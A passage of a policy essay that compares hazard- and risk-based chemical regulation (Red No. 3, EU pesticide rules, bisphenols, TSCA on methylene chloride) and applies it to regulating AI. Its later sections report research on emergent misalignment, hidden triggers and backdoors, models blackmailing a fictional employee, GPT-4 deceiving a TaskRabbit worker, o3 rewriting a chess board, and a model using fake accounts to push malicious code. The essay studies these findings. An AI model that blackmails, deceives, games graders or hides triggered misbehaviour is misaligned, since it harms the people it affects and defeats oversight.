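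This brings exposure back into the decision only in a limited way, because officials ask whether people come into contact with the substance but not whether the amount would hurt them. In 2016 the European Commission proposed replacing "negligible exposure" with "negligible risk" in the exception for endocrine disruptors. That would have let officials approve a sprayed product if the dose was low enough to be harmless, which is close to an ordinary risk assessment. The final 2018 criteria kept the old wording.

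The other exception, in Article 4(7), concerns the benefits of the pesticide. The EU may approve a substance that fails some of the cut-offs if it is needed to control a serious danger to plant health that no other available means, including non-chemical ones, can contain. The approval lasts at most five years. Users must keep exposure of people and the environment to a minimum, and each country that authorizes a product must plan how to phase the substance out. The exception excludes carcinogens without a threshold, which fits the idea that no dose of them is known to be safe.

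The EU's rules are therefore less rigid than the Delaney Clause. They also leave more room for judgment in the hazard finding, because officials who classify a carcinogen may consider whether the mechanism seen in animals operates in people. Evidence like that on Red No. 3 would not necessarily put a pesticide in category 1B. The dye remains legal in some foods in the EU, though under a different law.

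A law on misaligned AI models could borrow the idea of confinement by banning the release of such a model but letting researchers study it on isolated computers. Officials would have to decide how much contact with the outside world counts as negligible, which could be harder for a model that writes text for people to read than for an insecticide in a trap.

### The case for acting on hazard

Hazard-based rules need less evidence than risk-based ones, so they can be quicker and cheaper to apply. The petitioners against Red No. 3 cited two published studies and the conclusions several expert bodies had drawn from them, and FDA granted the petition within about three years. They did not have to measure how much dye children eat or show that anyone had fallen ill. They would have lost under the general safety standard, because FDA judged the dye safe at current exposures.

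The history of Red No. 3, however, is evidence against the claim that hazard-based rules are fast. FDA had its hazard finding in 1990, and the food ban takes effect 37 years later. A hazard-based rule shortens the argument once an agency begins to act, but the agency can still delay starting.

Poor exposure data are a stronger reason to ban a chemical based on hazard. A regulator who approves a pesticide must predict how farm workers will handle it, and the prediction may assume gloves and masks that workers don't wear in hot weather. Exposure can also come from several products at once. If the estimate is badly wrong, people may be harmed for years before anyone notices, especially by a disease such as cancer that takes decades to appear. This argument does little to justify the Red No. 3 ban, because the FDA had a usable estimate of the highest exposure and a wide safety margin above it.

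There is also a democratic argument for the clause. AJMC's *FDA Bans Red No. 3 Artificial Dye in Food, Ingested Drugs* (2025) quotes Peter Lurie, the president of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, who defended it by saying that Congress meant to keep chemicals that cause cancer in animals out of food. Legislators may reasonably decide that a food dye isn't worth even a doubtful risk, and they may not trust an agency under pressure from industry to decide each case well. If so, they made the clause rigid on purpose. But this argument only explains why FDA had to obey the clause, and Congress could still have chosen a better rule.

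Finally, supporters argue that a predictable ban pushes companies towards safer products. Under a risk-based rule, a company can often keep a hazardous chemical on the market by reducing exposure, for example with protective clothing or a lower concentration. If the company knows that regulators will almost certainly refuse a category 1B carcinogen, it has a reason to screen for carcinogens early and look for alternatives.

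### The case against

Critics answer that these rules ban useful products and spend effort on trivial risks. Ragnar Löfstedt argued for risk-based regulation in *Risk versus Hazard* (2011), and Nordlander and colleagues criticized the EU's growing use of hazard criteria in *Hazard v. Risk in EU Chemicals Regulation* (2010).

Banning a pesticide can mean losing important benefits. Farmers with fewer products to choose from may lose more of their crop, and they may have to use the remaining products more often, which helps pests become resistant. A regulator who looks only at the hazard never has to compare these losses with the harm that the ban prevents. The EU's exception for plant health addresses this problem only for serious dangers that nothing else can contain, so a pesticide doesn't qualify just because it is cheaper or more effective than the alternatives.

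Red No. 3 is a clearer example of effort spent on a trivial risk. Manufacturers have to reformulate food and medicines, and FDA has had to review the evidence, answer objections and change its regulations, to remove a risk that FDA itself thought unlikely to exist. The same people could have worked on reducing a greater harm.

Coneski and Rainer (2025), in *Does the Delaney Clause Interfere With FDA's Science-Based Decision-Making?*, add that Congress wrote the clause when scientists knew much less about how cancers arise. Like Boobis and colleagues, they point out that some carcinogens have safe thresholds and that some rodent tumours have little relevance to humans. Regulators in the EU, Australia and New Zealand considered the same kind of evidence on Red No. 3 and saw no need to ban it. Coneski and Rainer want Congress to amend the clause so that FDA can use all of the evidence. Both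 work for a law firm that advises food companies, but FDA's own findings on Red No. 3 support their argument.

Their argument is less convincing as a reason to abandon every hazard-based rule. Congress could keep the ban and let FDA discount a tumour when strong evidence shows that its mechanism doesn't operate in people. The rule would still ignore exposure, but it would rest on a better finding about the hazard to humans. It would also lead to more disputes about mechanisms. These could be long, because FDA admits it doesn't know exactly how Red No. 3 causes tumours.

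A rule that ignores exposure can ban something harmless, and how much that matters depends largely on what people lose. The ban on Red No. 3 is hard to justify scientifically, but consumers probably lose little, because the dye only makes food and pills red and manufacturers can use other colours. People could lose much more from a ban on a pesticide that farmers can't replace. Hazard-based rules make most sense where exposure is widespread and hard to measure, and where a safer substitute is available.

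### Bisphenol A and its replacement

A substitute may turn out to be no safer. Manufacturers have used bisphenol A (BPA) in some hard plastics, the linings of food cans and the coating on till receipts. It can act like the hormone oestrogen. As concern about BPA grew, many manufacturers replaced it with bisphenol S (BPS), which has a very similar structure, and sold the products as "BPA-free".

*Bisphenol S and F* (Rochester and Bolden, 2015) reviewed 32 laboratory and animal studies of two BPA replacements, BPS and BPF. Most found hormonal effects similar to those of BPA, at potencies of the same order of magnitude. The EU has since classified BPS as a category 1B reproductive toxicant and, in January 2023, formally identified it as an endocrine disruptor. Chemists call replacing a chemical with a similarly hazardous one a "regrettable substitution".

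The way companies replace banned chemicals weakens the claim that bans lead to safer products. A company that can no longer use a chemical will usually look for the replacement that works most like it and requires the fewest changes to the factory. That is often a close chemical relative, which may well share the hazard. The relative may also have been studied much less, so the lack of a hazard finding can be mistaken for evidence of safety.

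Companies can get around any rule that names a single substance by switching to a similar one, whether hazard or risk triggers the rule. The EU restricted BPA in receipt paper from January 2020 because of an estimated risk to the unborn children of cashiers who handle receipts. That restriction took exposure into account, but it named only BPA, so companies switched to BPS. A developer could get around a ban on one named AI model in the same way, by training the model a little further and releasing it under another name.

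Supporters of hazard-based rules reply that officials can regulate related chemicals as a group. The EU partly did this in December 2024, when it banned BPA in materials that touch food. The same regulation generally prohibits other bisphenols in those materials once officials have classified them as category 1A or 1B mutagens, carcinogens or reproductive toxicants, or as endocrine disruptors. It therefore covers BPS, but it would not cover a new bisphenol that nobody has tested.

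A stricter group rule would treat every bisphenol as hazardous until its maker showed otherwise. It would have stopped the switch from BPA to BPS, and it would give companies a reason to test a replacement before selling it. It would also ban any harmless bisphenols until someone paid to test them, and small differences in structure can greatly change a chemical's toxicity. The rule would work best for a group whose members mostly behave alike, and regulators need data on a fair number of them to know whether they do.

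## Judging a whole substance or each of its uses: US toxic substances law

A regulator can judge several chemicals at once, as in a rule on bisphenols as a group, or judge a single chemical separately for each of its uses. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried both making one judgment per chemical and making one per use. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that TSCA requires a judgment on each use. TSCA is a risk-based law, and both sides in the dispute accept that exposure matters.

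### The test of unreasonable risk

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976 and rewrote much of it in 2016. The act covers industrial chemicals and leaves food additives, medicines, cosmetics and pesticides to other laws. For a chemical already on the market, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first carries out a risk evaluation. If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must issue a rule that removes that risk. The rule can range from requiring a warning label to banning the chemical.

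EPA's *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) sets out the test. The agency must determine whether a chemical substance presents an unreasonable risk to health or the environment "under the conditions of use". Congress didn't define "unreasonable". EPA has to consider people who are more exposed or more susceptible than others, but it may not consider costs until it chooses among possible restrictions.

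A chemical's conditions of use are the intended, known or reasonably foreseen circumstances in which people make, process, distribute, use or dispose of it. They include manufacture and disposal as well as uses such as stripping paint or cleaning metal parts.

The wording of the test allows both readings. EPA must decide whether "a chemical substance" presents the risk, which suggests one answer per chemical. But it must decide this under the "conditions of use", and a chemical may have dozens of these, with very different exposures.

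### Methylene chloride, 2020 to 2024

The longest dispute over this wording concerned methylene chloride, the solvent that FDA is removing from fruit inks. Outside the food industry, people use it to strip paint, dissolve glue and remove grease. Long-term exposure can cause cancer, and a high concentration of vapour in a closed room can kill.

In June 2020 EPA published a risk evaluation with a separate finding for each of 53 conditions of use. It found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of them and none in the other six (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*). The cleared uses included manufacturing and disposal, and a coalition of community, labour and environmental groups challenged the evaluation in court (Earthjustice, *Trump's EPA Sued Over Understating Risks of Deadly Chemical*). After a change of administration, EPA asked the court to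 send the case back so it could reconsider the cleared uses. The court agreed in July 2021 (EPA notice, 2022).

EPA replaced the 53 findings with a single one in November 2022. EPA's *Methylene Chloride; Revision to Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) Risk Determination* (2022) states that methylene chloride presents an unreasonable risk "as a whole chemical substance". EPA listed 52 of the 53 uses as ones that "drive" this risk, meaning those that contribute enough to account for the finding. The exception was distribution in commerce. The new finding superseded the orders that had cleared six uses.

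The count rose from 47 to 52 uses because EPA stopped assuming that workers always wear protective equipment properly. EPA also began to make a single finding for the chemical as a whole at the same time, but that change did not add the five uses. The agency could have dropped its assumption about protective equipment and still made 53 separate findings.

In May 2024, EPA banned 40 of the 53 conditions of use and allowed 13 commercial or industrial ones under strict controls, according to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026). The bans covered all consumer uses and most commercial ones. Laboratories, for example, could still use the solvent, and so could factories that turn it into a refrigerant. Where EPA allowed a use, employers had to keep the solvent's average concentration in the air below 2 parts per million over eight hours and 16 parts per million over 15 minutes.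 The existing workplace limits from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) were 25 and 125 parts per million.

Although EPA had reached one verdict on the whole chemical, it still wrote different restrictions for different uses.

### Exposure from several uses

Public health groups prefer a single finding partly because people can be exposed to the same chemical in several places. Suppose a furniture restorer breathes a solvent from glue at work, with a hazard quotient of 0.6, and from paint stripper at home, with a quotient of 0.7. An assessor who looks at each use alone may clear both because each quotient is below 1. If both exposures contribute to the same harm over the same period, the restorer's total is 1.3.

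A single finding makes it natural to add these exposures together but doesn't guarantee it. TSCA requires EPA only to explain whether it considered combined exposure. The 2022 finding on methylene chloride still relied on the 2020 scientific analysis, which estimated exposure separately for each use. An agency that judges each use separately can still count the other uses as background exposure, much as regulators account for exposure from food when they set limits for drinking water.

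Whether the agency counts an exposure at all matters more. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, objected that the 2020 evaluation had ignored the general public's exposure to methylene chloride. EPA had excluded releases that another law it administers might cover, and EDF (2020) noted that the agency's own scientific advisers had criticized the omission. A single verdict on the whole substance would have left out the same exposures.

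EPA's 2024 procedures rule made the single finding standard practice. In the same rule, EPA also concluded that it has no authority to exclude known uses or exposures from an evaluation as a category, according to a summary by Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that specializes in chemicals. EPA may give a lighter, qualitative review to uses that contribute very little.

Industry's main complaint is that a single finding overstates risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* argued in the methylene chloride case that the whole-chemical approach conflicts with TSCA's requirements and shuts out practices that reduce risk. The concern is reasonable. If one of a chemical's 50 uses causes nearly all the harm, a finding that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk is true but of little use to customers who rely on the other 49, and they may stop using the chemical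 anyway. EPA partly addresses this by listing the uses that drive the risk, though customers who read only the overall finding won't see the list.

### Protective equipment

Assumptions about masks and gloves can change a risk estimate more than the choice between judging a whole substance and judging each of its uses. Suppose the air in a workshop contains 50 parts per million of a solvent, and a respirator cuts what the worker breathes by a factor of 25. A worker who wears it all day breathes an average of 2 parts per million, while one who wears it for half the day averages 26, or 13 times as much.

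EPA's evaluation of methylene chloride assumed that workers always wore respirators in nearly 30 conditions of use. EDF calculated that this assumption led the agency to downgrade 74% of its risk estimates for those uses. EDF also criticized EPA for treating a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 as acceptable for workers, when the agency nearly always uses standards 10 or 100 times more protective for the general population.

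Industry sees the opposite error in the 2022 revision. Many factories supply respirators, and OSHA's standards require them in some conditions, so an estimate for unprotected workers may describe a workplace that doesn't exist. EPA replied that it accepted that some workers wear equipment properly but would not assume that they *always* do. That is a weaker claim than saying nobody does, but EPA still relied on estimates for unprotected workers.

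Both assumptions are poor substitutes for data. Respirator use is probably much more consistent at a well-run chemical plant than at a one-person bathtub refinishing business. An agency could estimate this for each use, which would improve a single finding on the whole substance as much as separate findings on each use.

### Cleared uses and state law

When EPA makes separate findings for each use, it can issue an order clearing a use. The order is a final decision, so opponents can challenge it in court, as the coalition did in 2020. It also generally prevents states from adding new restrictions on that use for the risks EPA considered, though some older state laws are exempt and states can seek waivers.

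When EPA finds that a whole chemical presents an unreasonable risk, it does not clear any of the chemical's uses, so states can restrict all of them, at least until EPA issues its own rule. Industry groups argue that this defeats part of the purpose of the 2016 amendments, because companies that sell nationwide wanted a single national decision. But it also protects people in states with stricter standards if the federal evaluation missed something.

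TSCA lets a company ask EPA to evaluate a chemical, largely at the company's expense. Industry groups also argue that few companies will want to pay for this if the agency must examine uses they have no part in and can't clear the one use they care about.

These arguments conflict with the case for counting combined exposure. If EPA clears a use by itself and later finds that several small exposures add up to a serious one, the earlier order may be hard to undo, and states may have lost the power to act in the meantime. A company that invests in a factory because of a clearance has a fair interest in keeping that clearance. The sensible compromise is probably for EPA to clear a use only after counting the other exposures of the people it affects.

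### The 2026 ruling and the proposed procedures rule

EPA came under new leadership before judges heard the challenge to the 2024 ban. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the agency told the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit it would not defend two of its earlier positions at oral argument.

In *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, decided on 15 September 2026, the court struck down both the 2024 rule and the risk finding behind it. It also rejected a petition from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that wanted stricter rules. According to Jones, the court held that EPA must evaluate each condition of use and connect the evidence of unreasonable risk to the use it restricts. The judges also found that EPA lacked substantial evidence for assuming that workers go without protective equipment, and they questioned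 whether the agency had shown why its much lower air limits were necessary.

Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, stresses that the court held EPA to "substantial evidence", a more demanding standard than the one that applies to most federal agencies. This makes separate findings harder to defend, because EPA may now need good data on exposure and protective equipment for each of 53 uses, whereas one well-documented use might once have supported a finding on the whole chemical.

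Writing for the health group Toxic-Free Future, Hitchcock (2026) argues in *Court's methylene chloride decision leaves public health in danger* that, after 12 years of work to restrict methylene chloride, the ruling leaves consumers and workers exposed to a chemical that EPA has known for decades can kill. Industry answers that EPA can still regulate the uses it shows to be dangerous. Both are right. The ruling did not declare methylene chloride safe, but EPA has to repeat much of the work, and companies don't have to comply with the 2024 bans or limits in the meantime.

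EPA had already begun to abandon the single finding in September 2025, when it proposed to rescind or revise parts of its 2024 procedures rule and return to separate findings. According to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026), the proposal would also let the agency leave out uses and exposures that it considers unlikely to create an unreasonable risk. Public health groups object most to this kind of omission, because an agency can't discover that small exposures add up if it excludes them at the start. The proposal suggests that EPA would consider information about how workers use protective equipment but doesn't make clear at which step, according to the National Law Review.

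EPA planned to publish the final version in April 2026, but its evaluations still seemed to follow the old approach that summer. *EPA Draft TSCA Risk Evaluation of Ethylene Dibromide* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that an August draft on this chemical, an additive in leaded aviation fuel, identified "significant contributions" to unreasonable risk. That wording fits a single finding for the whole substance, to which several uses contribute. The September ruling makes such a finding hard to sustain with or without the new rule, although another appeals court could still read TSCA differently.

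### The trigger and the object of a rule

EPA's 2022 finding shows that a risk-based law can attach its verdict to a whole substance. The agency considered exposure and still reached one conclusion about methylene chloride. Whether hazard or risk triggers a restriction is therefore a separate choice from whether the law judges the substance or its uses, and US and EU regulators have tried all four combinations:

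| Trigger | Verdict on the whole substance | Verdict on a particular use |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | EU cut-offs for active substances in pesticides | FDA's ban on methylene chloride in fruit inks |
| Risk | EPA's 2022 finding on methylene chloride | EPA's 2020 findings on methylene chloride |

The 2024 rule adds a further choice, because a regulator who condemns a whole substance can still permit some of its uses under controls.

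Judging each use separately works best when officials can keep the uses apart. For example, they can inspect a laboratory to check that its solvent stays there. This approach works less well for solvent sold in shops, because a customer who buys it to remove grease may use it to strip a bathtub. Judging the whole substance makes more sense when its uses are hard to keep apart, or when the same people are exposed through several of them.

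Legislators face the same choice with AI. They could restrict a model because of the combined risk from all its uses, without finding the model hazardous in itself, or they could regulate only particular uses. A general-purpose model is more like the can on the shelf than the solvent in the laboratory, because people can use it for a new purpose by typing a different request.

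## Experiments on misalignment: what lies in the model and what in the situation

A toxicologist tests whether a chemical causes tumours by giving it to some animals and not to others, and keeping everything else the same. AI researchers study misalignment in a similar way. Some train copies of one model on different data and ask them the same questions, so that any difference in the answers must come from the training. Others keep the model the same and change its situation. A law that applies to the model itself makes more sense if misalignment comes from the training than if it comes from the situation.

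### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on examples of one narrow task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In every example the assistant supplied code with a security hole that the user hadn't asked for, and didn't warn the user about it. Their paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, later appeared in *Nature*.

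According to Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, which the original rarely did. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original gave none. For example, when the researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this spread from a narrow task to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

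Betley and colleagues also trained two control groups. One learned from secure code. The other learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for the flaws for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also notes. Since the assistant's answers in the second control were identical to those in the original insecure-code training, insecure code alone can't be the cause. They suggested that a teacher's request gives the assistant an innocent reason to write flawed code, which it lacks when it slips a security hole into a stranger's program.

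A toxicologist would call this experiment hazard identification, since it establishes an effect by comparison with controls. The insecure code corresponds to the chemical and the model to the rat, so the experiment identifies a hazard that a training set poses to models. The trained model's answers to a questionnaire are only indirect evidence about whether it will harm people.

The 20% figure also depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that it comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions registered in advance.

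Schreiber and Goldstein wrote a broader test of 240 unfinished sentences, on themes such as deception and power seeking, and had another AI model score the completions. One sentence was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal of trust. A copy of the model DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on insecure code had the speaker track the person down with a gun, while a copy trained on secure code had the speaker end the friendship.

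The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. Of 12 open-weight models, only two showed it consistently, and three more showed it in one of two training runs. Both of the consistent models had more than 200 billion parameters, and across 13 models the effect tended to be stronger in larger ones (a correlation of 0.67). Negative results in some subjects don't cancel a positive result in others, as with Red No. 3, which caused tumours only in male rats. The small models are therefore weak evidence about large ones. But because results vary between models, someone has to test a model trained on bad data before a regulator can conclude that it is misaligned.

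### How much bad training it takes

Several studies have measured something like a dose-response relation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. When the bad examples gave subtly wrong health advice, mild misalignment appeared once they made up a quarter of the set. Insecure code was less potent, in the toxicologist's sense, because it had to make up three quarters of the set to have that effect.

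Schreiber and Goldstein varied the length of training instead. They saved copies of each model as it trained and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code control. For DeepSeek-V3.1, that was step 8 of 40, when the model had already learned at least 93% of the coding task. Stopping early would have prevented emergent misalignment in five of the seven training runs that produced it, while keeping at least 90% of what the model was supposed to learn. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of overtraining.

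That seems too optimistic as a general claim. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. Stopping training early enough to prevent this always left a good deal of the task unlearned. It may not even make sense to want a model that gives reckless medical advice but otherwise behaves well, though Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that one could be used to test medical students.

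The last safe copy is like a no-observed-adverse-effect level, which a small study can set too high. The threshold can also look too high because the test uses the wrong questions. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary, helpful chat. On plain questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When a system prompt told the model to format its answer as Python code, the rate rose to 22% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and to 25% for one trained on 90%. Some misalignment was already detectable at 5% insecure code.

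The threshold seems to be above 90% on plain questions and is at or below 5% with a coding prompt. Wang and colleagues found misalignment on plain questions at 75%, but they diluted the insecure code with secure code. Chat examples probably suppress the effect on plain questions better than secure code does, because they teach the model how to behave in a chat.

All of these are doses that the model receives. None of these experiments measured a dose-response relation for people, which would show how the harm grows as they use a misaligned model more or give it more access.

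### A "toxic persona" and its removal

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. As a model processes text, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break these activations down into about 2.1 million features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. They then narrowed the list in three steps:

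1. They compared how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 that had increased most.
2. They "steered" the models by adding a feature to the activations of the original GPT-4o, to see whether it became misaligned, and by subtracting the feature in misaligned copies, to see whether they recovered.
3. They took the ten features with the strongest effects and read the texts that activated each one most.

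The strongest of the ten features responded mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. The change in its activity separated all the misaligned models in the main comparison from all the aligned ones. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the questionnaire detected any misalignment.

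Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many characters, including villains, from its initial training text. In their account, fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the villains, because villains are more likely to give such answers, which makes the model behave like a villain in other ways too. In another experiment that supports this, they rewarded reasoning models for wrong advice without showing them any examples, and these models also became misaligned. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in some of the models' written reasoning.

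IARC would class this as mechanistic evidence, which normally strengthens a hazard finding and does so here, because steering shows that the feature helps to cause the behaviour. But the same experiment makes the hazard harder to assign to particular models, since steering works on the ordinary GPT-4o because the persona is already there. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that several other groups have converged on similar features. Fine-tuning seems to change how readily the persona appears, which is a matter of propensity. A law that treated the mere presence of such a feature as the hazard might cover nearly every large model trained on human writing, while a law based on how active the feature is would need a cut-off.

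The misalignment was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the misaligned answers of a fine-tuned GPT-4o to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, even though health advice is unrelated to code. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and some misbehaviour remained on a wider set of tests. Wang and colleagues caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

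A chemist can also turn a toxic molecule into a harmless one, but a regulator would treat the result as the different substance it is. A retrained model has slightly different weights and may keep the same name. Light retraining could evade a ban on a named model, but it could also remove the reason for the ban. The regulator would have to test the new version to know whether that reason still applied.

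Dubiński and colleagues show how such a test could mislead. They took copies of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and fine-tuned them on 10,000 examples of good chat. On plain questions the misalignment almost vanished. With the Python prompt, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate on plain questions, while a GPT-4o never trained on the insecure code gave no misaligned answers. The retraining removed most of the misalignment, but a rate of 0.41% would still matter in a product that answers millions of coding requests.

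### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Betley and colleagues had built an extreme version of this. They trained a model to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt; otherwise it seemed normal. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said in The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* that the misalignment is "hidden unless you know the backdoor". Even without a deliberate trigger, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 65% of the time when the prompt resembled a coding task, up from 20%.

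Dubiński and colleagues found that ordinary mixtures of training data can create triggers by accident. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, a fifth of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

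They also retested the classroom control, which had seemed to show that a harmless purpose prevents misalignment. They trained the newer GPT-4.1 on those examples and found almost no misalignment on plain questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when they worded the questions like a teacher's request. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. In GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%, so the original conclusion holds fairly well for the model that Betley and colleagues mainly studied, but not for every model.

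The nearest parallel in toxicology is the route of exposure. Titanium dioxide may cause cancer when inhaled as a fine dust, and a feeding study wouldn't reveal that. But a toxicologist has only a few routes to check, mainly the mouth, the skin and the lungs, whereas nobody can list all the prompts a model might receive.

The prompts that trigger misalignment can also be hard to guess. Some developers use inoculation prompting, in which an instruction during training makes bad behaviour seem expected, so that the model doesn't learn it as a general habit. Dubiński and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that it was a malicious, evil assistant while training it on insecure code. The model then behaved well without a system prompt, but it gave misaligned answers when a prompt described it as "maximally truth-seeking". In a related experiment, even a prompt with the opposite meaning to the training instruction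 could trigger misalignment. The problem was smaller when models were trained on their own answers or on written reasoning, conditions closer to those in which large developers use inoculation.

A tester who doesn't know what the model trained on will probably miss cues like these. If a law required tests for misalignment, regulators would therefore have good reason to ask for the training data as well as the model.

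### The blackmail scenario and its critics

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* placed existing models in an invented situation instead of training a model to misbehave. The model played an AI assistant pursuing an objective for a fictional organization. It learned from an email that an employee who might block the objective was having an affair with a colleague. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair to protect its objective.

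This is also hazard identification, similar to testing a chemical at the highest dose an animal can tolerate. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) note in *Lessons from a Chimp* that, by Anthropic's own account, the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the objective and put the model under strong pressure. They accept that the study shows models can produce harmful behaviour, but argue that it reveals little about propensity or about how often anything similar would happen in real use.

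Toxicologists have good reason to use high doses, because detecting an effect that is rare at ordinary doses would otherwise take thousands of animals. Anthropic can defend its experiments in the same way. But Boobis and colleagues replied, about rodent studies, that a positive result at such a dose should only start an investigation, and this applies to Anthropic's experiments too.

The experiment can measure how often a model resorts to blackmail in such a situation, but a risk estimate also requires knowing how often real agents face one, which the experiment can't show. If a model resorts to blackmail in half of these situations, and one task in 10 million presents one, a company whose agents carry out 20 million tasks a day should expect about one blackmail attempt a day. If only one task in a billion does, the company should expect about one attempt every 100 days.

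Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, criticize the whole field of research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes until one of them, Herb Terrace, went through video recordings and found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting his chimpanzee, Nim.

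The paper finds similar faults in work on AI. In one well-known story, GPT-4 claimed to be blind so that a worker on the website TaskRabbit would help it with a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser. In another study, models "hacked" a chess game, but the definition of hacking included unexpected moves, which could have been just bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues accept that the finding was sound for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

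They also object to describing models with words such as "pretending". They compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster is weak evidence of how the actor behaves off stage. They argue that in many scenarios, researchers give a model two conflicting goals and then report its choice as sinister. A model that is told to recommend a particular dessert, and then learns that another is better, faces the same kind of conflict, but nobody would find its answer alarming.

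The paper tries to answer several likely objections, including that anecdotes are good enough when the worst case is catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues reply that we can't tell from a single incident whether it reflects a tendency or an accident, and that the stakes shouldn't change how we read the evidence. This seems right, although the stakes can reasonably change how much evidence a government waits for before acting. The dispute between IARC and its critics was about the same distinction.

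Another objection is that it doesn't matter whether a model is scheming or only following instructions, because the harm is the same. Summerfield and colleagues answer that a model that follows instructions is much less worrying, since people can tell it what to do. This answer is weaker for agents whose operators write careless instructions. In some of these experiments, researchers told models to achieve a goal at all costs, and a busy manager might easily write the same thing.

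The distinction matters for the law, however. If the blackmail comes mainly from the prompt, rules for the companies that deploy agents would address the cause. If it comes from the model, those companies could write careful prompts and still have the problem, so the rules would need to cover the developer. To find out which, researchers would have to vary the pressure, the instructions and the alternatives one at a time. Summerfield and colleagues recommend this kind of work and praise the study by Betley and colleagues for carefully testing how far its effect generalized.

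In August 2026, CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* reported that a model had created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) identifies the model as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and reports that it pressured a real software developer during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The incident is evidence against the objection that models behave this way only in fictional scenarios, but a single incident doesn't show how often they do it.

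Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better, but they disagree about the reason. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have recognized that they were being tested. Better training would mean that the hazard has shrunk, but if the models recognized the test, they could behave worse outside it.

### Siding with the grader

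*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to reduce this problem. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model trained this way may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. The second tendency, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking, looks the same as the first as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

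To separate the two, the researchers changed what the model believed. They wrote thousands of documents, such as style guides and news articles, in which the grader prefers one thing and the developers prefer the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. If they had stated the grader's preference in the prompt instead, the model might have disbelieved it or suspected a test.

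One set of documents concerned whether to write text in code with single or double quotation marks, a choice that makes no practical difference. The measure of reward-seeking is a gap between two rates:

gap = rate of single quotes when the grader prefers single and the developers double − rate of single quotes when the grader prefers double and the developers single

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference. The documents have to give the two conflicting preferences because, in early trials, a model that learned one authority's preference often attributed it to the others too. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it mostly identified the right authority.

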